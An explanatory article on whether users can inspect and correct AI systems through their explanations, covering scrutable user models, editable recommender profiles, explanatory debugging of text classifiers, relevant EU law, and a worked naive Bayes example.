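# Scrutability and controllability of AI explanations: evaluating whether users can inspect and correct a model

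## What it means to inspect and correct a model through its explanation

Scrutability and controllability are two criteria for judging the explanations that come with the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both concern what a person can do with an explanation, rather than whether it is true, short or convincing. Scrutability is how far a person can examine what a system assumes and why, and correct those assumptions. Controllability is how far a person can change the explanation, a single output or the system behind both by acting on the explanation. Researchers apply these criteria to teaching software, recommender systems (programs that pick films, articles or products for a person) and machine learning more generally, but they do not agree on what either word means.

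*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a program to sort her email. Messages from her colleague Bob should go to "sports" if they mention hockey, to "project" if they concern Alice and Bob's joint work, and to a "Bob" folder otherwise. The program might wrongly file a message from Bob about a hockey game under "project". Beside the message, it shows the words that determined its choice, with "Bob" in larger type than "hockey", and lets Alice raise or lower each word's importance.

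The program learns from Alice's old mail how common each word is in each folder and how full each folder is. These numbers are the model. For each new message, the program combines them into a score for each folder and predicts the folder with the highest score. Suppose the "project" and "sports" folders are equally full, "Bob" is six times as common in project mail as in sports mail, and "hockey" is three times as common in sports mail as in project mail. Together, the two words favour "project" by two to one. If Alice raises the importance of "hockey" until it favours "sports" by twelve to one, the two words together favour "sports" by two to one, and the message moves to that folder.

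*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. This definition covers a list of words, a heatmap over an image or a paragraph of text, and it does not require that anyone be able to respond by correcting the model.

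### Honest accounts and plausible reasons

Alice's edit makes sense only if the word list is true. *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) distinguishes transparency from justification. Transparency is an honest account of how a system reaches its outputs, while justification is a plausible reason that may have no link to the computation. The mail program could use a large neural network to file Bob's message and then print "this resembles your other project mail" because people tend to accept such sentences. According to the paper, recommender systems often give only justifications, either because the algorithm is too complex to describe or because the company wants to protect it.

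A justification may be adequate for someone who only wants a rough idea of why a film was recommended. It is a poor basis for a correction, since Alice could waste time lowering the weight of a word that never influenced the recommendation.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the model's actual workings. Nauta and colleagues call it correctness, and Kulesza and colleagues call it soundness. An explanation can be faithful even when the model's predictions are wrong. If the program files mail by sender when it should file by topic, a faithful explanation will look wrong to Alice, and she needs to see that to correct the program. An explanation can also look wrong because the method that produced it is flawed, and Nauta and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a person cannot tell by looking whether the method or the model is at fault.

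An explanation can also be accurate but leave out the important part. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a model that uses 10,000 features and an explanation that names the ten most informative ones. The word causing Alice's trouble could be among the features left out, even if everything in the explanation is true.

### Four things a correction can change

A claim that users can "correct the system" means little until it names what they change. There are at least four candidates.

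Some corrections change the facts a system holds about a person, which researchers call a user model. *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives the example of Jane, who wonders why her personalised electronic newspaper includes an item on Flipper films. She may have once rated several animal films highly, or ordered some from an online shop that passed the information on. If she no longer likes such films, she can change her user model, but this does not change the rules that produce headlines from it.

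Alice can change the explanation without changing how the message is classified. If she filters out common words or asks for more detail, the message stays under "project".

Alice can also drag the message into "sports", which corrects that one output. Many programs also treat the move as a training example, but Alice cannot tell the program why she moved the message. As Kulesza and colleagues put it, she has to hope that the program identifies the topic, not the sender, as the reason.

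Raising the importance of "hockey" changes how the model files future messages, including hockey messages from people other than Bob. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reserve the word "correctability" for this kind of change. A person makes targeted changes to the system to make its decisions correct, either by relabelling data or by constraining the learning process. Their broader term, "interactivity", also covers systems that only let a person explore the model's workings step by step.

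In some designs, a single edit changes the record of the user, the explanation and what the model will do next. The film recommender that Balog and colleagues built averages the user's ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, of the films that carry each tag, such as "adventure". The tag's weight is how far that average is from a neutral rating. The program then turns the weights into sentences, for instance that the user does not like adventure films unless they are also thrillers. A user who disagrees can change a weight to 1 or −1, or delete it, and the recommendations change immediately. In a conventional recommender, someone whose tastes had changed would usually have to alter many old ratings to get a comparable effect.

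In Alice's program the targets come apart much more easily, and a study that measures one of them has not measured the rest.

### Five definitions that do not match

Kay argues that a scrutable user model should let people access the value of any part of it, along with a record of the processes that produced that value, and should give them control over the model. Her strongest reason is that users "should be able to feel in control". That is a claim about users' experience, but she mostly describes access to data.

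Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff came to the word from recommender systems. In their work, scrutability means allowing users to tell the system that it is wrong, a wording that Balog and colleagues repeat. It is one of seven aims that an explanation may serve. The other six are:

- transparency, or showing how the system works;
- trust, or confidence in the system;
- effectiveness, or better decisions;
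- efficiency, or faster decisions;
- persuasiveness, or greater willingness to accept what the system recommends;
- satisfaction, which includes ease of use.

The list of aims dates from 2007, and later authors have adjusted it. *Justification vs. Transparency* (2023), a study of explanations in a recommender of scientific papers, drops satisfaction from its primary goals and adds debugging, which it lists separately from scrutability. The aims can also conflict. An explanation that sells a product well may stress its attractive features and omit how the algorithm chose it. For this reason, *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) asks evaluators to always state which aim they are investigating and choose metrics that suit it. For example, a finding that people trust a system more when it provides explanations doesn't show whether they can correct it.

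In the broader literature on explainable AI, the usual term is controllability. Nauta and colleagues include it among twelve properties of a good explanation and summarize it as "Can the user influence the explanation?" Their wording refers only to the explanation, so a user might control, correct or interact with it without affecting the model.

*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) uses the same term, controllability, for whether the user perceives some level of control over the system. Signs of it include being able to reverse actions, correct the system, filter the explanation or ask questions about it. The framework places controllability under user experience, with satisfaction and trust, and the measures it reports for that whole group apply only once people have an explanation in front of them. Controllability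 in this sense is how much control people say they have, rather than what their actions change.

*Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) defines scrutability as whether explanations correspond exactly to the recommendations, which is the definition furthest from the others. The test is whether, and how, the list of items would change if the explanation were different. A system can pass without any user intervention, and Chen and colleagues say that the criterion mainly serves the people who design models. They cite the film recommender of Balog and colleagues as a representative example, even though Balog and colleagues used scrutability to mean that users get a direct way to revise their own model.

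Three imaginary versions of Alice's program show how much hangs on the choice. One displays an accurate word list with no controls. Another has sliders that redraw the word list but leave the filing alone. The last has sliders that work, but Alice takes them for decoration. Treating the word weights as a record of Alice's preferences, the definitions give roughly these verdicts:

| Definition | Accurate list, no controls | Sliders that change only the list | Working sliders that Alice overlooks |
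|---|---|---|---|
| Kay: examine and control the user model | In part | In part | Yes |
| Tintarev and Masthoff: tell the system it is wrong | No | Unclear: Alice can object, to no effect | Yes |
| Nauta and colleagues: influence the explanation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues: perceive some control | No | Yes, while Alice believes in them | No |
| Chen and colleagues: explanations match outputs | Yes | No | Yes |

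The middle column is the worrying one because a program whose controls have no effect on the filing can still satisfy two of the five definitions. A questionnaire would not reveal this problem unless Alice had already noticed it. Perceived control can still be worth measuring, but it differs from actual control, so readers have to check which of the two a paper reports.

### Seeing without changing, and changing without seeing

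Balog and colleagues describe scrutability and transparency as closely tied but add that neither implies the other. If Alice has a word list without sliders, she can see a fault but can't correct it. It is at least as common for users to be able to change a model without seeing how it works. In much of interactive machine learning, people supply labelled examples and the model updates, but they can't see why a given example changed the outputs. Kulesza and colleagues describe this as treating the system as a black box. Recommender users are in a similar position when they can only delete items from their history and change old ratings.

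*How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) reviews 222 human-computer interaction papers and sorts them partly by whether they assume a passive or an active user. In papers on transparency, users usually only receive information, while in papers on scrutability and debugging they send corrections back.

The same review distinguishes the last two. In work on scrutability, the system's behaviour rests on a user model that people can access and control, and the typical question is "What else does the system think I (don't) know?" In work on debuggability, people inspect the system to fix its errors, so they ask how to detect an error, what caused it and how a change will affect everything else. Jane's wish for the newspaper to be right about her fits scrutability, while Alice is closer to debugging because she wants the mail program to stop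 making a mistake. Eiband and colleagues present the distinction as a guide to how researchers use the terms, with some overlap, and Alice's case falls in the overlap. Her program learned its word weights from her mail and serves only her, so a single weight can both reflect her preferences and be a fault in the model. Kulesza and colleagues call her task debugging. In their method, explanatory debugging, the system explains a prediction and the user corrects the system by editing that explanation.

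The distinction is clearer when one model serves many people. Jane is the authority on whether she likes Flipper films, but not on whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. Correcting a shared model would also change everyone else's outputs.

### The five steps of a correction

For a correction to help, a person has to find the explanation, understand it, spot a fault in it, make an edit that takes effect, and end up with a better system. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if four out of five people who reached each step completed it, only about a third would complete all five.

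In a small study of teaching software, people dropped out at different points. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, a paper from the University of Sydney, describes Tutor3, a web-based tutor that asks students eight questions, such as whether they want to learn the material or revise it. The answers determine which passages appear on a page. A link reading "How was this page adapted to you?" leads to an explanation that marks included text in green and excluded text in red. Five people worked through an introductory Unix course as a fictitious student, thinking aloud.

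Finding the explanation was the worst obstacle. Three of the five participants needed help to locate the link, and a fourth saw the explanation only because a browser fault displayed it without a click. A study can measure this step by counting how many people open the explanation without being prompted. A study that puts the explanation in the middle of the screen and tells participants to read it doesn't test whether they can find it.

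Understanding came more easily, but it was sometimes partial. One participant read the coloured page correctly but did not realise that it also showed what the page would say if an answer were different. The worksheet could reveal this because participants had to write out how a sentence would read if Fred, the fictitious student, had chosen to revise. Such predictions are a much stricter test than asking people whether they understood.

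Changing the system was a separate skill. One person understood the explanation but could not work out how to reach the profile. Another missed the explanation but changed an answer in the profile and compared the two versions of the page by eye. This worked for text the program had added but not for text it had left out. To measure whether an edit takes effect, an experimenter has to compare the system before and after the edit and identify which of the four targets changed. It also matters how much of the effect users can see. Kulesza and colleagues cite research on learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when it seemed to make no difference.

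The Tutor3 study had five participants, so it can show that the steps fail separately but not how often. It also left two of the steps untested. Participants did not have to spot a fault, because the worksheet told them which answer to change. A proper test would plant a known fault and count both the people who find it and the false alarms. This requires a faithful explanation, because readers cannot find a fault that the explanation does not show.

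The study also did not examine whether the changed page taught anyone more. An edit can take effect as intended and still do harm. When Alice raises the weight of "hockey", Bob's message goes to the right folder, but a project update that ends by mentioning last night's game might wrongly go there too. Kulesza and colleagues accept that users' feedback may make predictions worse, and they recommend making every change easy to undo. To find out whether the system has improved, evaluators have to measure its accuracy on new cases, not on the one that prompted the correction.

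## The view that people are owed a way to inspect and correct what a system holds about them

Some arguments for letting people correct a system do not depend on its accuracy on new cases, though that is a fair test of a mail filter. The best developed of these arguments come from Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney who has worked mostly on teaching software. She thinks people have a claim on a user model because it is about them. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, which she co-wrote, gives three motives for making teaching software scrutable: control over private information, software that can account for its actions, and better learning.

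### Kay's three arguments

The argument from private information applies most strongly to models that last. Kay, in *Learner Control* (2001), describes a learner model (a user model of a student) that many programs share and that might grow over decades. She considers it the one part of a teaching system where control is essential. Critics had also complained that adaptive systems infer too much from too little evidence, and a student who can read the inferences is well placed to catch the bad ones.

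The argument about accountability starts from a teaching program's authority over what a student reads. Kay and her co-author want the program to give the real reasons for its choices, not just plausible ones, so that the learner stays in control of the machine. Kay also finds it inconsistent to tell students to take responsibility for their learning while a program they cannot understand manages it. She expects programmers to be more accountable when they know that learners will have access to the model.

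Kay hopes that an open model will help students reflect on their learning and plan it. Several teaching programs of the time had a "skillometer", a small display of the system's current estimate of the student's skills. She calls this a good first step, but a scrutable model would also show how the system reached each estimate. Students could then experiment with the model. For example, they could set it to describe someone far more knowledgeable, watch how the teaching changed, and undo the edit.

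Kay (2006), in *Scrutable Adaptation*, adds that a user model can protect people from self-deception because it records what they have done. Letting people correct the model could weaken this protection. A student who believes she has mastered fractions could overwrite an entry based on test answers that suggest otherwise. Kay accepts that users may enter false information, by accident or on purpose. She proposes keeping what people say about themselves distinguishable from what the system has observed them do.

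Only the third argument rests on a prediction that an experiment could refute, that students with open models learn more. The other two concern what people are entitled to, so low usage does not count against them in the same way. Most students in the first trial of the Tutor software never explored how it adapted to them, but Kay would not regard that as a refutation. She expects learners to go for very long periods without exerting control, and asks only that they be able to when they want to. She admits that extra controls are costly to build, can distract students from learning, and are bloat for someone who never uses them.

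### Storing evidence and working out beliefs later

Kay's technical proposal is the accretion representation. Most programs that adapt to a person store a current value, such as "likes Flipper films: yes", and overwrite it when something changes. Accretion instead keeps the evidence and works out the value only when a program requests it. Personis, a software framework built on this idea, arranges a user model as a tree. Each leaf, called a component, stands for one attribute of the person. The framework's two basic operations are "tell" and "ask".

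A program that learns something about the user "tells" the model. Personis adds the time, the name of the program and the type of evidence, and appends the item to the component's list. Kay distinguishes five types:

- explicit evidence, which the person gives directly;
- observation, which programs collect unobtrusively;
- "exmachina" evidence, which comes from the machine's own actions, such as having told a student a fact;
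- stereotypes, or assumptions about people of a certain kind;
- inferences from other knowledge in the model.

Kay's example of Jane and her personalised newspaper, Mynews, shows what this makes possible. Suppose that the component for Flipper films holds these four items, invented here for illustration:

| Month | Source | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Mynews rating page | Explicit | Jane gives a Flipper film top marks |
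| April | Online shop | Observation | Jane orders two more |
| May | Reader categories | Stereotype | Parents of young children tend to like them |
| September | Jane's profile page | Explicit | Jane says she does not like them |

When Mynews chooses the headlines, it requests the value of this component. Personis first filters out any evidence that Mynews isn't allowed to see, and a function called a resolver then turns the rest into an answer. A resolver that uses the latest explicit statement would return that Jane dislikes Flipper films, while one that counts items for and against would return that she likes them, by three to one. Both answers can coexist because the model does not store a verdict, and the Personis documentation urges developers to "embrace inconsistency".

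If Jane asks why Mynews treats her as liking Flipper films, the program can show her the list of evidence. It can also reconstruct its conclusion from June by ignoring later evidence. Jane can add a statement of her own, and Kay also wants users to decide which sources may contribute, which types of evidence each program may see, and which resolvers it may use. Jane could therefore bar the shop from reporting her purchases, or allow Mynews to use only what she has said explicitly.

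The design also creates a problem for Jane, because her September statement is just one more item on the list, and the resolver that counts items overrides it. For her correction to take effect, she has to know that a resolver exists and what it does. This is easy enough when the rule is "trust the latest statement", but Personis allows resolvers of any sophistication, including Bayesian models that weigh every item by probability. She could still read the evidence then, but might not be able to follow how it led to the conclusion.

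A student who finds the entry "minuend" in a system's model of her mathematics knowledge can't correct it unless she knows that a minuend is the number from which another is subtracted, so Kay wants the model to include explanations of its terms. Users also need an overview of large models, and Kay's group built a viewer that could show up to 700 concepts on one screen.

### Preferences that a person can delete sentence by sentence

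Recommender systems usually hold much messier information than a list of dated statements. Balog and colleagues used a film recommender to test how much accuracy a system would lose if it reduced that information to a few sentences that the user could read and reject. The tag weights that the recommender averages from a user's ratings are crude on their own, because someone may dislike most science fiction and still love films about space exploration.

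The program therefore also gives weights to pairs of tags. Suppose a user has rated six science fiction films, giving −1 to the four that have nothing to do with space exploration and 1 to the two that do. The average for science fiction is −1/3, which becomes that tag's weight. The average for the pair is 1, and the program subtracts the weight of the first tag from it:

1 − (−1/3) = 4/3

For a science fiction film about space, the two weights add up to 1, the user's average rating for such films. A template then turns the pair into a sentence saying that the user doesn't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration. Other templates use "especially if" or "if". Balog and colleagues stop at pairs because they think people can naturally judge a statement about kinds of science fiction, but not one about kinds of space-exploration science fiction.

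Hundreds of ratings from one user could produce many such statements. The program gives priority to those with a large weight, good statistical support and wide coverage, and adds them one at a time so that each covers films the earlier ones missed. The coverage measure penalises tags that apply to nearly all or hardly any of a user's films, which rules out uninformative statements such as "you like TV shows".

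In the fully transparent version, only the top five statements influence the recommendations. In the partially transparent version, the user sees the top statements, but all the candidate statements influence the recommendations. A user trying to correct this version could therefore delete every statement shown, and other preferences would still affect the recommendations.

Balog and colleagues compared the versions with 122 people recruited online, who rated 20 to 80 films and later judged a set of recommendations. The score ran from 0 to 1 and gave more credit for good films near the top of the list. Restricting the system to five visible statements lowered the score for the first five recommendations from 0.66 to 0.54. When the system also considered each film's popularity with other users, the score fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. But a list of the most popular films, the same for everyone,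 scored 0.72. Much of the quality therefore came from a popularity term that users can't see in their sentences or edit.

Participants also checked the five sentences. For each one, they chose the first accurate version from a series that removed the example film or one of the tags. They accepted the full preference, with or without its example, for 57% of single-tag sentences and 34% of sentences about pairs of tags. For about a third of the sentences, they agreed only that they liked or disliked the example film. The program had often generalised wrongly from a correct rating. This supports Kay's claim that people can catch inferences drawn from too little evidence, although some of the disagreement may reflect poor tags.

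Correcting the mistakes had little effect on the recommendations. When the researchers replaced the rejected statements with the next best candidates, the score for the first five recommendations rose from 0.748 to 0.751 with popularity included and fell from 0.543 to 0.530 without it. Neither change was statistically significant. Balog and colleagues conclude that they achieved scrutability, which is fair if the word means that users can revise the model. The result is very weak evidence that revision improves recommendations. The researchers suggest that the system made too little use of the feedback, since it dropped rejected statements but did not strengthen accepted ones.

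### A text profile as the only thing the system knows

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting people rewrite their profile however they like, which gives them more precise control than deleting sentences. The system would describe a person's tastes in a short text and recommend items from that text alone, so no hidden record of past clicks would continue to influence the results after the person edited the text.

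The task has two parts. "Scrutable user model generation" takes a person's interactions with items, such as ratings, reviews or viewing time, along with descriptions of the items, and produces a natural-language summary of the person's preferences. The summary should be accurate, fit within a fixed length, and support both future recommendations and scrutiny by that person. "Scrutable NL-based recommendation" (NL stands for natural language) uses the summary to put a set of candidate items in at least a partial order.

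The first definition includes a length limit because a longer text can capture more of a person's tastes but takes more effort to check. Without a limit, a program could produce a complete profile by restating every rating in prose, but few people would ever correct it. Radlinski and colleagues leave the right length as an open problem, and the results for the five-statement recommender suggest why it is hard. Its recommendations improved substantially as the number of statements rose from five to fifteen, but this also tripled the amount to read.

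One example starts with a person who liked *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Star Trek*, *Kill Bill* and other films, and disliked *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. The first summary describes this person as liking science fiction, prison films and dramas about unique personalities, and disliking romantic comedies, Second World War films and complicated films. The recommendations include *The Green Mile*, a prison drama, and *The Waterboy*, a broad comedy.

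The person then rewrites the summary. They remove the reference to prison and replace the dislike of romantic comedies with a dislike of drunken behaviour and young people's antics, with an exception for more refined romances. They write that violence is unwelcome unless the cinematography is as good as Quentin Tarantino's. Science fiction should be positive, especially at the end of the week, and Pixar films are fine, except that the person has seen them all. The new recommendations are *Roman Holiday*, *No Country for Old Men*, *Arrival* and *The Iron Giant*.

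The example illustrates the proposal and is not an experimental result. A rating of *The Hangover* can't show whether the viewer objected to romance or to drunkenness, but the viewer can explain this in free text. Users can also describe what they would like to watch from now on, even if they have never watched it, and a new user could write a description before rating anything.

The proposal makes the profile readable, but a language model still has to interpret it. If the model takes "positive science fiction" to mean films with good reviews, the user will see an accurate profile but get strange recommendations. The proposal therefore depends on how reliably edits to a text profile change the recommendations, which researchers have since tested.

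### What European law grants

Kay's argument had legal support from the start. In 2001, she cited the 1995 European data protection directive, which entitled people to receive the data about them in intelligible form, along with any available information about its source. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, keeps and extends this right.

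Article 15 lets people find out whether an organisation is processing their personal data and obtain a copy. They can also learn why the data is processed, who receives it and, if the organisation got it from someone else, any available information about its source. Jane could use Article 15 to discover that the online shop had passed on her orders. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own.

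Whether personal data is accurate depends on what it is for. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's answers were personal data, but that he could not use the right of rectification to correct the wrong ones because they accurately recorded what he knew on the day. A learner model raises the same issue. A student could have an answer removed if it belonged to somebody else, but a record of her own mistakes is accurate even if she has since mastered the subject.

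Article 15 lets a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the data, when an organisation makes a decision about them solely by automated means and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

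The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles one of the questions that Kay wants a system to answer: "What would it present if I were a rich man?" A company that invokes trade secrets has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

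The word "actually" rules out, in principle, a justification that is merely plausible. The ruling gives no method for checking that an explanation is faithful, and checking is difficult when the system is a large neural network.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a human takes part in the decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit scoring, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in the procedure. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it.

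The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so its date may not have moved. But it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, and people will probably find it hard to invoke before December 2027.

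None of these provisions gives a person the right to correct a model. If the credit agency's file on the phone customer lists an unpaid bill that belongs to someone else, the agency must correct the file under Article 16 of the GDPR, and her score may rise. If the file is accurate but the model gives far too much weight to her postcode, she has no inaccurate fact to correct. If the decision was fully automated, Article 22 generally lets her contest it and ask for a human to intervene. She may then get her phone contract, but the model will still treat her neighbours as it did before.

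One reason for this limit is that changing the weight of a postcode would alter the scores of people who never asked for the change. But the limit means the law secures only part of what Kay wants. She would let users decide which kinds of evidence a program may use and how it may interpret that evidence, while a right of rectification covers only whether the evidence is correct.

### When there is no belief to show

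Inspection and correction are simplest when a system stores statements about a person that the person can read and dispute. Many modern systems don't store such statements. Radlinski and colleagues note that recommenders commonly represent a user as an embedding, a list of numbers that places the person at a point in an abstract space. The numbers work together, so usually no single number means "likes Flipper films". Showing Jane the whole list would satisfy a demand for access, but she would find nothing in it that she could correct.

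Radlinski and colleagues propose avoiding such representations and routing everything through text. Another answer is to treat the network as a very complicated resolver. Jane could still see the ratings and purchases that went into it and remove the ones she objected to, but the system would have no readable account of how it reached its conclusion from them.

Pardos, Fan and Jiang (2018), in *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild*, offer a partial reply based on a course recommender they built for the University of California, Berkeley. They used anonymised records of 2.2 million enrolments by about 108,000 undergraduates to train a skip-gram, a simple neural network first used on language. Given one course, it learns to predict which others a student took at around the same time. It represents each course as a list of numbers, and courses that students take alongside similar courses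 get similar lists, even if nobody has labelled their subjects.

People can query the resulting space because it is linear, which means that adding and subtracting its points can give meaningful results. A student can name an interest and see which courses lie close to it. The researchers could also check the space against an independent source, the registrar's list of courses so alike that students can't earn full credit for both. A network trained only on behaviour can therefore hold information that people can query and compare with known facts, even though nobody entered it explicitly.

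The recommender's other component is a recurrent network, which reads a student's enrolment history in order and predicts the next semester's courses. It applies many non-linear transformations, which Pardos and colleagues acknowledge make it more opaque. They use visualisation techniques to extract some information from it. These may show that the network groups certain students or courses together, but they don't give a student an entry to amend. Stating an interest steers the search for related courses, which is separate from whatever the recurrent network has inferred from the student's record.

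The reply is also stronger for courses than for people. The space that students can query describes how courses relate to one another across thousands of past enrolments, and no single student is the authority on that. Pardos and colleagues warn that a system trained on past enrolments may perpetuate undesirable patterns in them. If students from one department have always avoided statistics, the recommender may steer later students away from it too, and a student who checks her own record will find no errors in it.

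## Explanations as a means of debugging the model

When a student's record is accurate but the system has learned something wrong, someone has to change how the system behaves, because correcting the record won't help. Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett, Weng-Keen Wong and Simone Stumpf treat this as a programming problem. In their view, a system that has learned from a person's examples is a program with bugs, its user has to debug it, and an explanation is good if it helps them do so.

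Kay would defend access to a user model even if few people used it. By the debugging standard, even an accurate explanation fails if nobody uses it or if it leads people to make the system worse. The debugging view is therefore easier to test than Kay's. The group published several tests between 2010 and 2015, and the early results were discouraging.

### Why the job falls to the user

*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) asks who can fix mistakes in a machine-learned program. The specialist who wrote the learning algorithm can't repair every copy that has adapted to a different user. The specialist also can't tell what counts as a mistake in a user's sports folder, because only that user knows what belongs there. Yet most software doesn't let users say why a prediction was wrong.

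The researchers first wanted to know what people would say to such a program if they could. They used a routine social science task, labelling passages of an interview transcript with codes such as "seeking information". A researcher labelled the transcripts and then changed 30% of the labels at random. Nine students received printed copies, presented as a computer's work. They corrected the labels by hand and explained their reasons.

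Many of the reasons involved a link between one passage and the next, or a combination of words, such as "why does" as a sign that the speaker wants information. Common text classifiers consider words one at a time. A program that tried every combination would find mostly irrelevant ones, but a person can name the few that matter.

The group then built AutoCoder, a program that labels transcripts, shows its reasons and accepts new reasons from the user. Seventy-four people each tried two of its four versions. One was basic, and another showed more of the program's logic, for example that the absence of a question mark counted as evidence. A third showed the program's confidence in each label and how often it was using each one, and the last combined these displays.

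Only the version with confidence and label counts improved the program significantly. Accuracy rose by an average of 18% over a program that learned from the changed labels alone, but individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. With the other versions, many corrections made the program worse. The combined version contained everything in the successful one, so the extra detail may have confused people and led them to give worse corrections.

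*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes a prototype that the group built before AutoCoder, an email program that displayed an adjustable bar for each of the roughly 6,000 words it used. Eleven pairs of students spent 40 minutes filing messages from the energy company Enron. The pairs ran into an average of 29 obstacles each while filing only 16 messages. About 40% of the obstacles involved choosing which word to change, and 28% involved working out how a change would affect, or had affected, the program's other predictions. One participant marked "resume" as a required word for the folder of job applications and then asked why the message hadn't moved.

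### Seven principles for explanations that people can correct

In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues set out seven principles for explanatory debugging. Three concern the explanation and four concern the correction.

An explanation should be sound, or faithful to the model, even when the model is complicated. A person who misunderstands the system will probably choose the wrong fix, and people stop trusting explanations that look too simple. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper. The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to features such as tempo and energy. The least sound explanation described this process as a single test on a single feature. One participant who saw that explanation could not understand why the program "keeps going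 back" to loudness, and the three lowest trust ratings came from the group that received it.

An explanation should also be complete. In the same study, three of the four people who understood the recommender best had received the soundest and most complete explanations. The researchers had expected an intermediate version to be the best compromise, but most people who received it ranked near the bottom in understanding. With only four or five people per version, these differences are suggestive at most.

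The third principle, not to overwhelm people, conflicts with the other two. If a full and accurate explanation would be too long to read, Kulesza and colleagues advise the designer to consider a simpler model or one that uses fewer features. The need for an explanation then limits how complex the system can be.

The first principle for correction is that explanations should be actionable. People tend to ignore explanations when they can't see the benefit, so the controls should be part of the explanation. Users then don't have to remember what they learned on one screen and apply it on another. Changes should also be reversible so that people can experiment without fear of doing lasting damage, although they still have to notice the damage to undo it.

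The system should always honour the user's feedback. An earlier prototype from the group combined the weight a user chose for a word with the weight the program had calculated, so the result could be far from what the user wanted. This frustrated people because the program didn't seem to follow their instructions. But it isn't always obvious how to honour feedback. A user might file two nearly identical messages differently a month apart, or give a word a weight that conflicts with the messages they have filed.

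Finally, the system should show small changes, such as a 9% rise in its confidence in a prediction. A single correction may not move any message to another folder, and users who see no effect may give up, as they did with the learning thermostats.

In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) call explanatory debugging the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning. They apply its principles to later methods, including some that retrain neural networks on explanations people have corrected. They add that the exchange between user and model should be iterative, and conclude that no general method yet satisfies all the principles.

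### How moving a slider changes the model

The group demonstrated the principles with EluciDebug, a program that resembles an email client and sorts messages into two folders. One panel explains the prediction for the selected message. Another lists every word the model uses, with a bar for each folder. Users can drag these bars up or down, and can also add or remove words.

The model is multinomial naive Bayes, a standard method for classifying text. It calculates the probability that a message d belongs to a folder c:

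Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the share of the training messages that are in the folder. Pr(d) is the same for every folder, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Pr(d | c) is how likely the folder would be to produce this message, and the model gets it by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the message, including repeats:

Pr(d | c) = Pr(w₁ | c) × Pr(w₂ | c) × … × Pr(wₖ | c)

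The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others once the folder is known. The probability of a single word w comes from counting:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p for all words + sum of F for all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The smoothing term, p, is usually 1. It acts as an imaginary extra occurrence. Without it, a word that had never appeared in a folder would have a probability of zero there, which would cancel all the other evidence. Each word has its own p in each folder, and the slider changes this value. When Alice drags up the sports bar for "hockey", the program calculates as if it had seen the word in sports mail more often than it has.

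Suppose Alice's two folders contain equal numbers of messages, the model knows only four words, and each folder has 16 training words. These figures are invented. Adding 1 for each of the four words gives each folder a denominator of 20. Alice then raises the smoothing term for "hockey" in the sports folder from 1 to 11, which raises that folder's denominator to 30.

| Word | Count in project | Count in sports | Probability in project | Probability in sports, before | Probability in sports, after |
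|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bob | 6 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| hockey | 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.433 |
| team | 7 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.367 |
| monday | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.133 |

Before the change, the message "bob hockey" scores 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175 for project and 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 for sports, so it goes to project. After the change, the sports score rises to 0.067 × 0.433, or about 0.0289, and the message moves to sports as Alice wanted.

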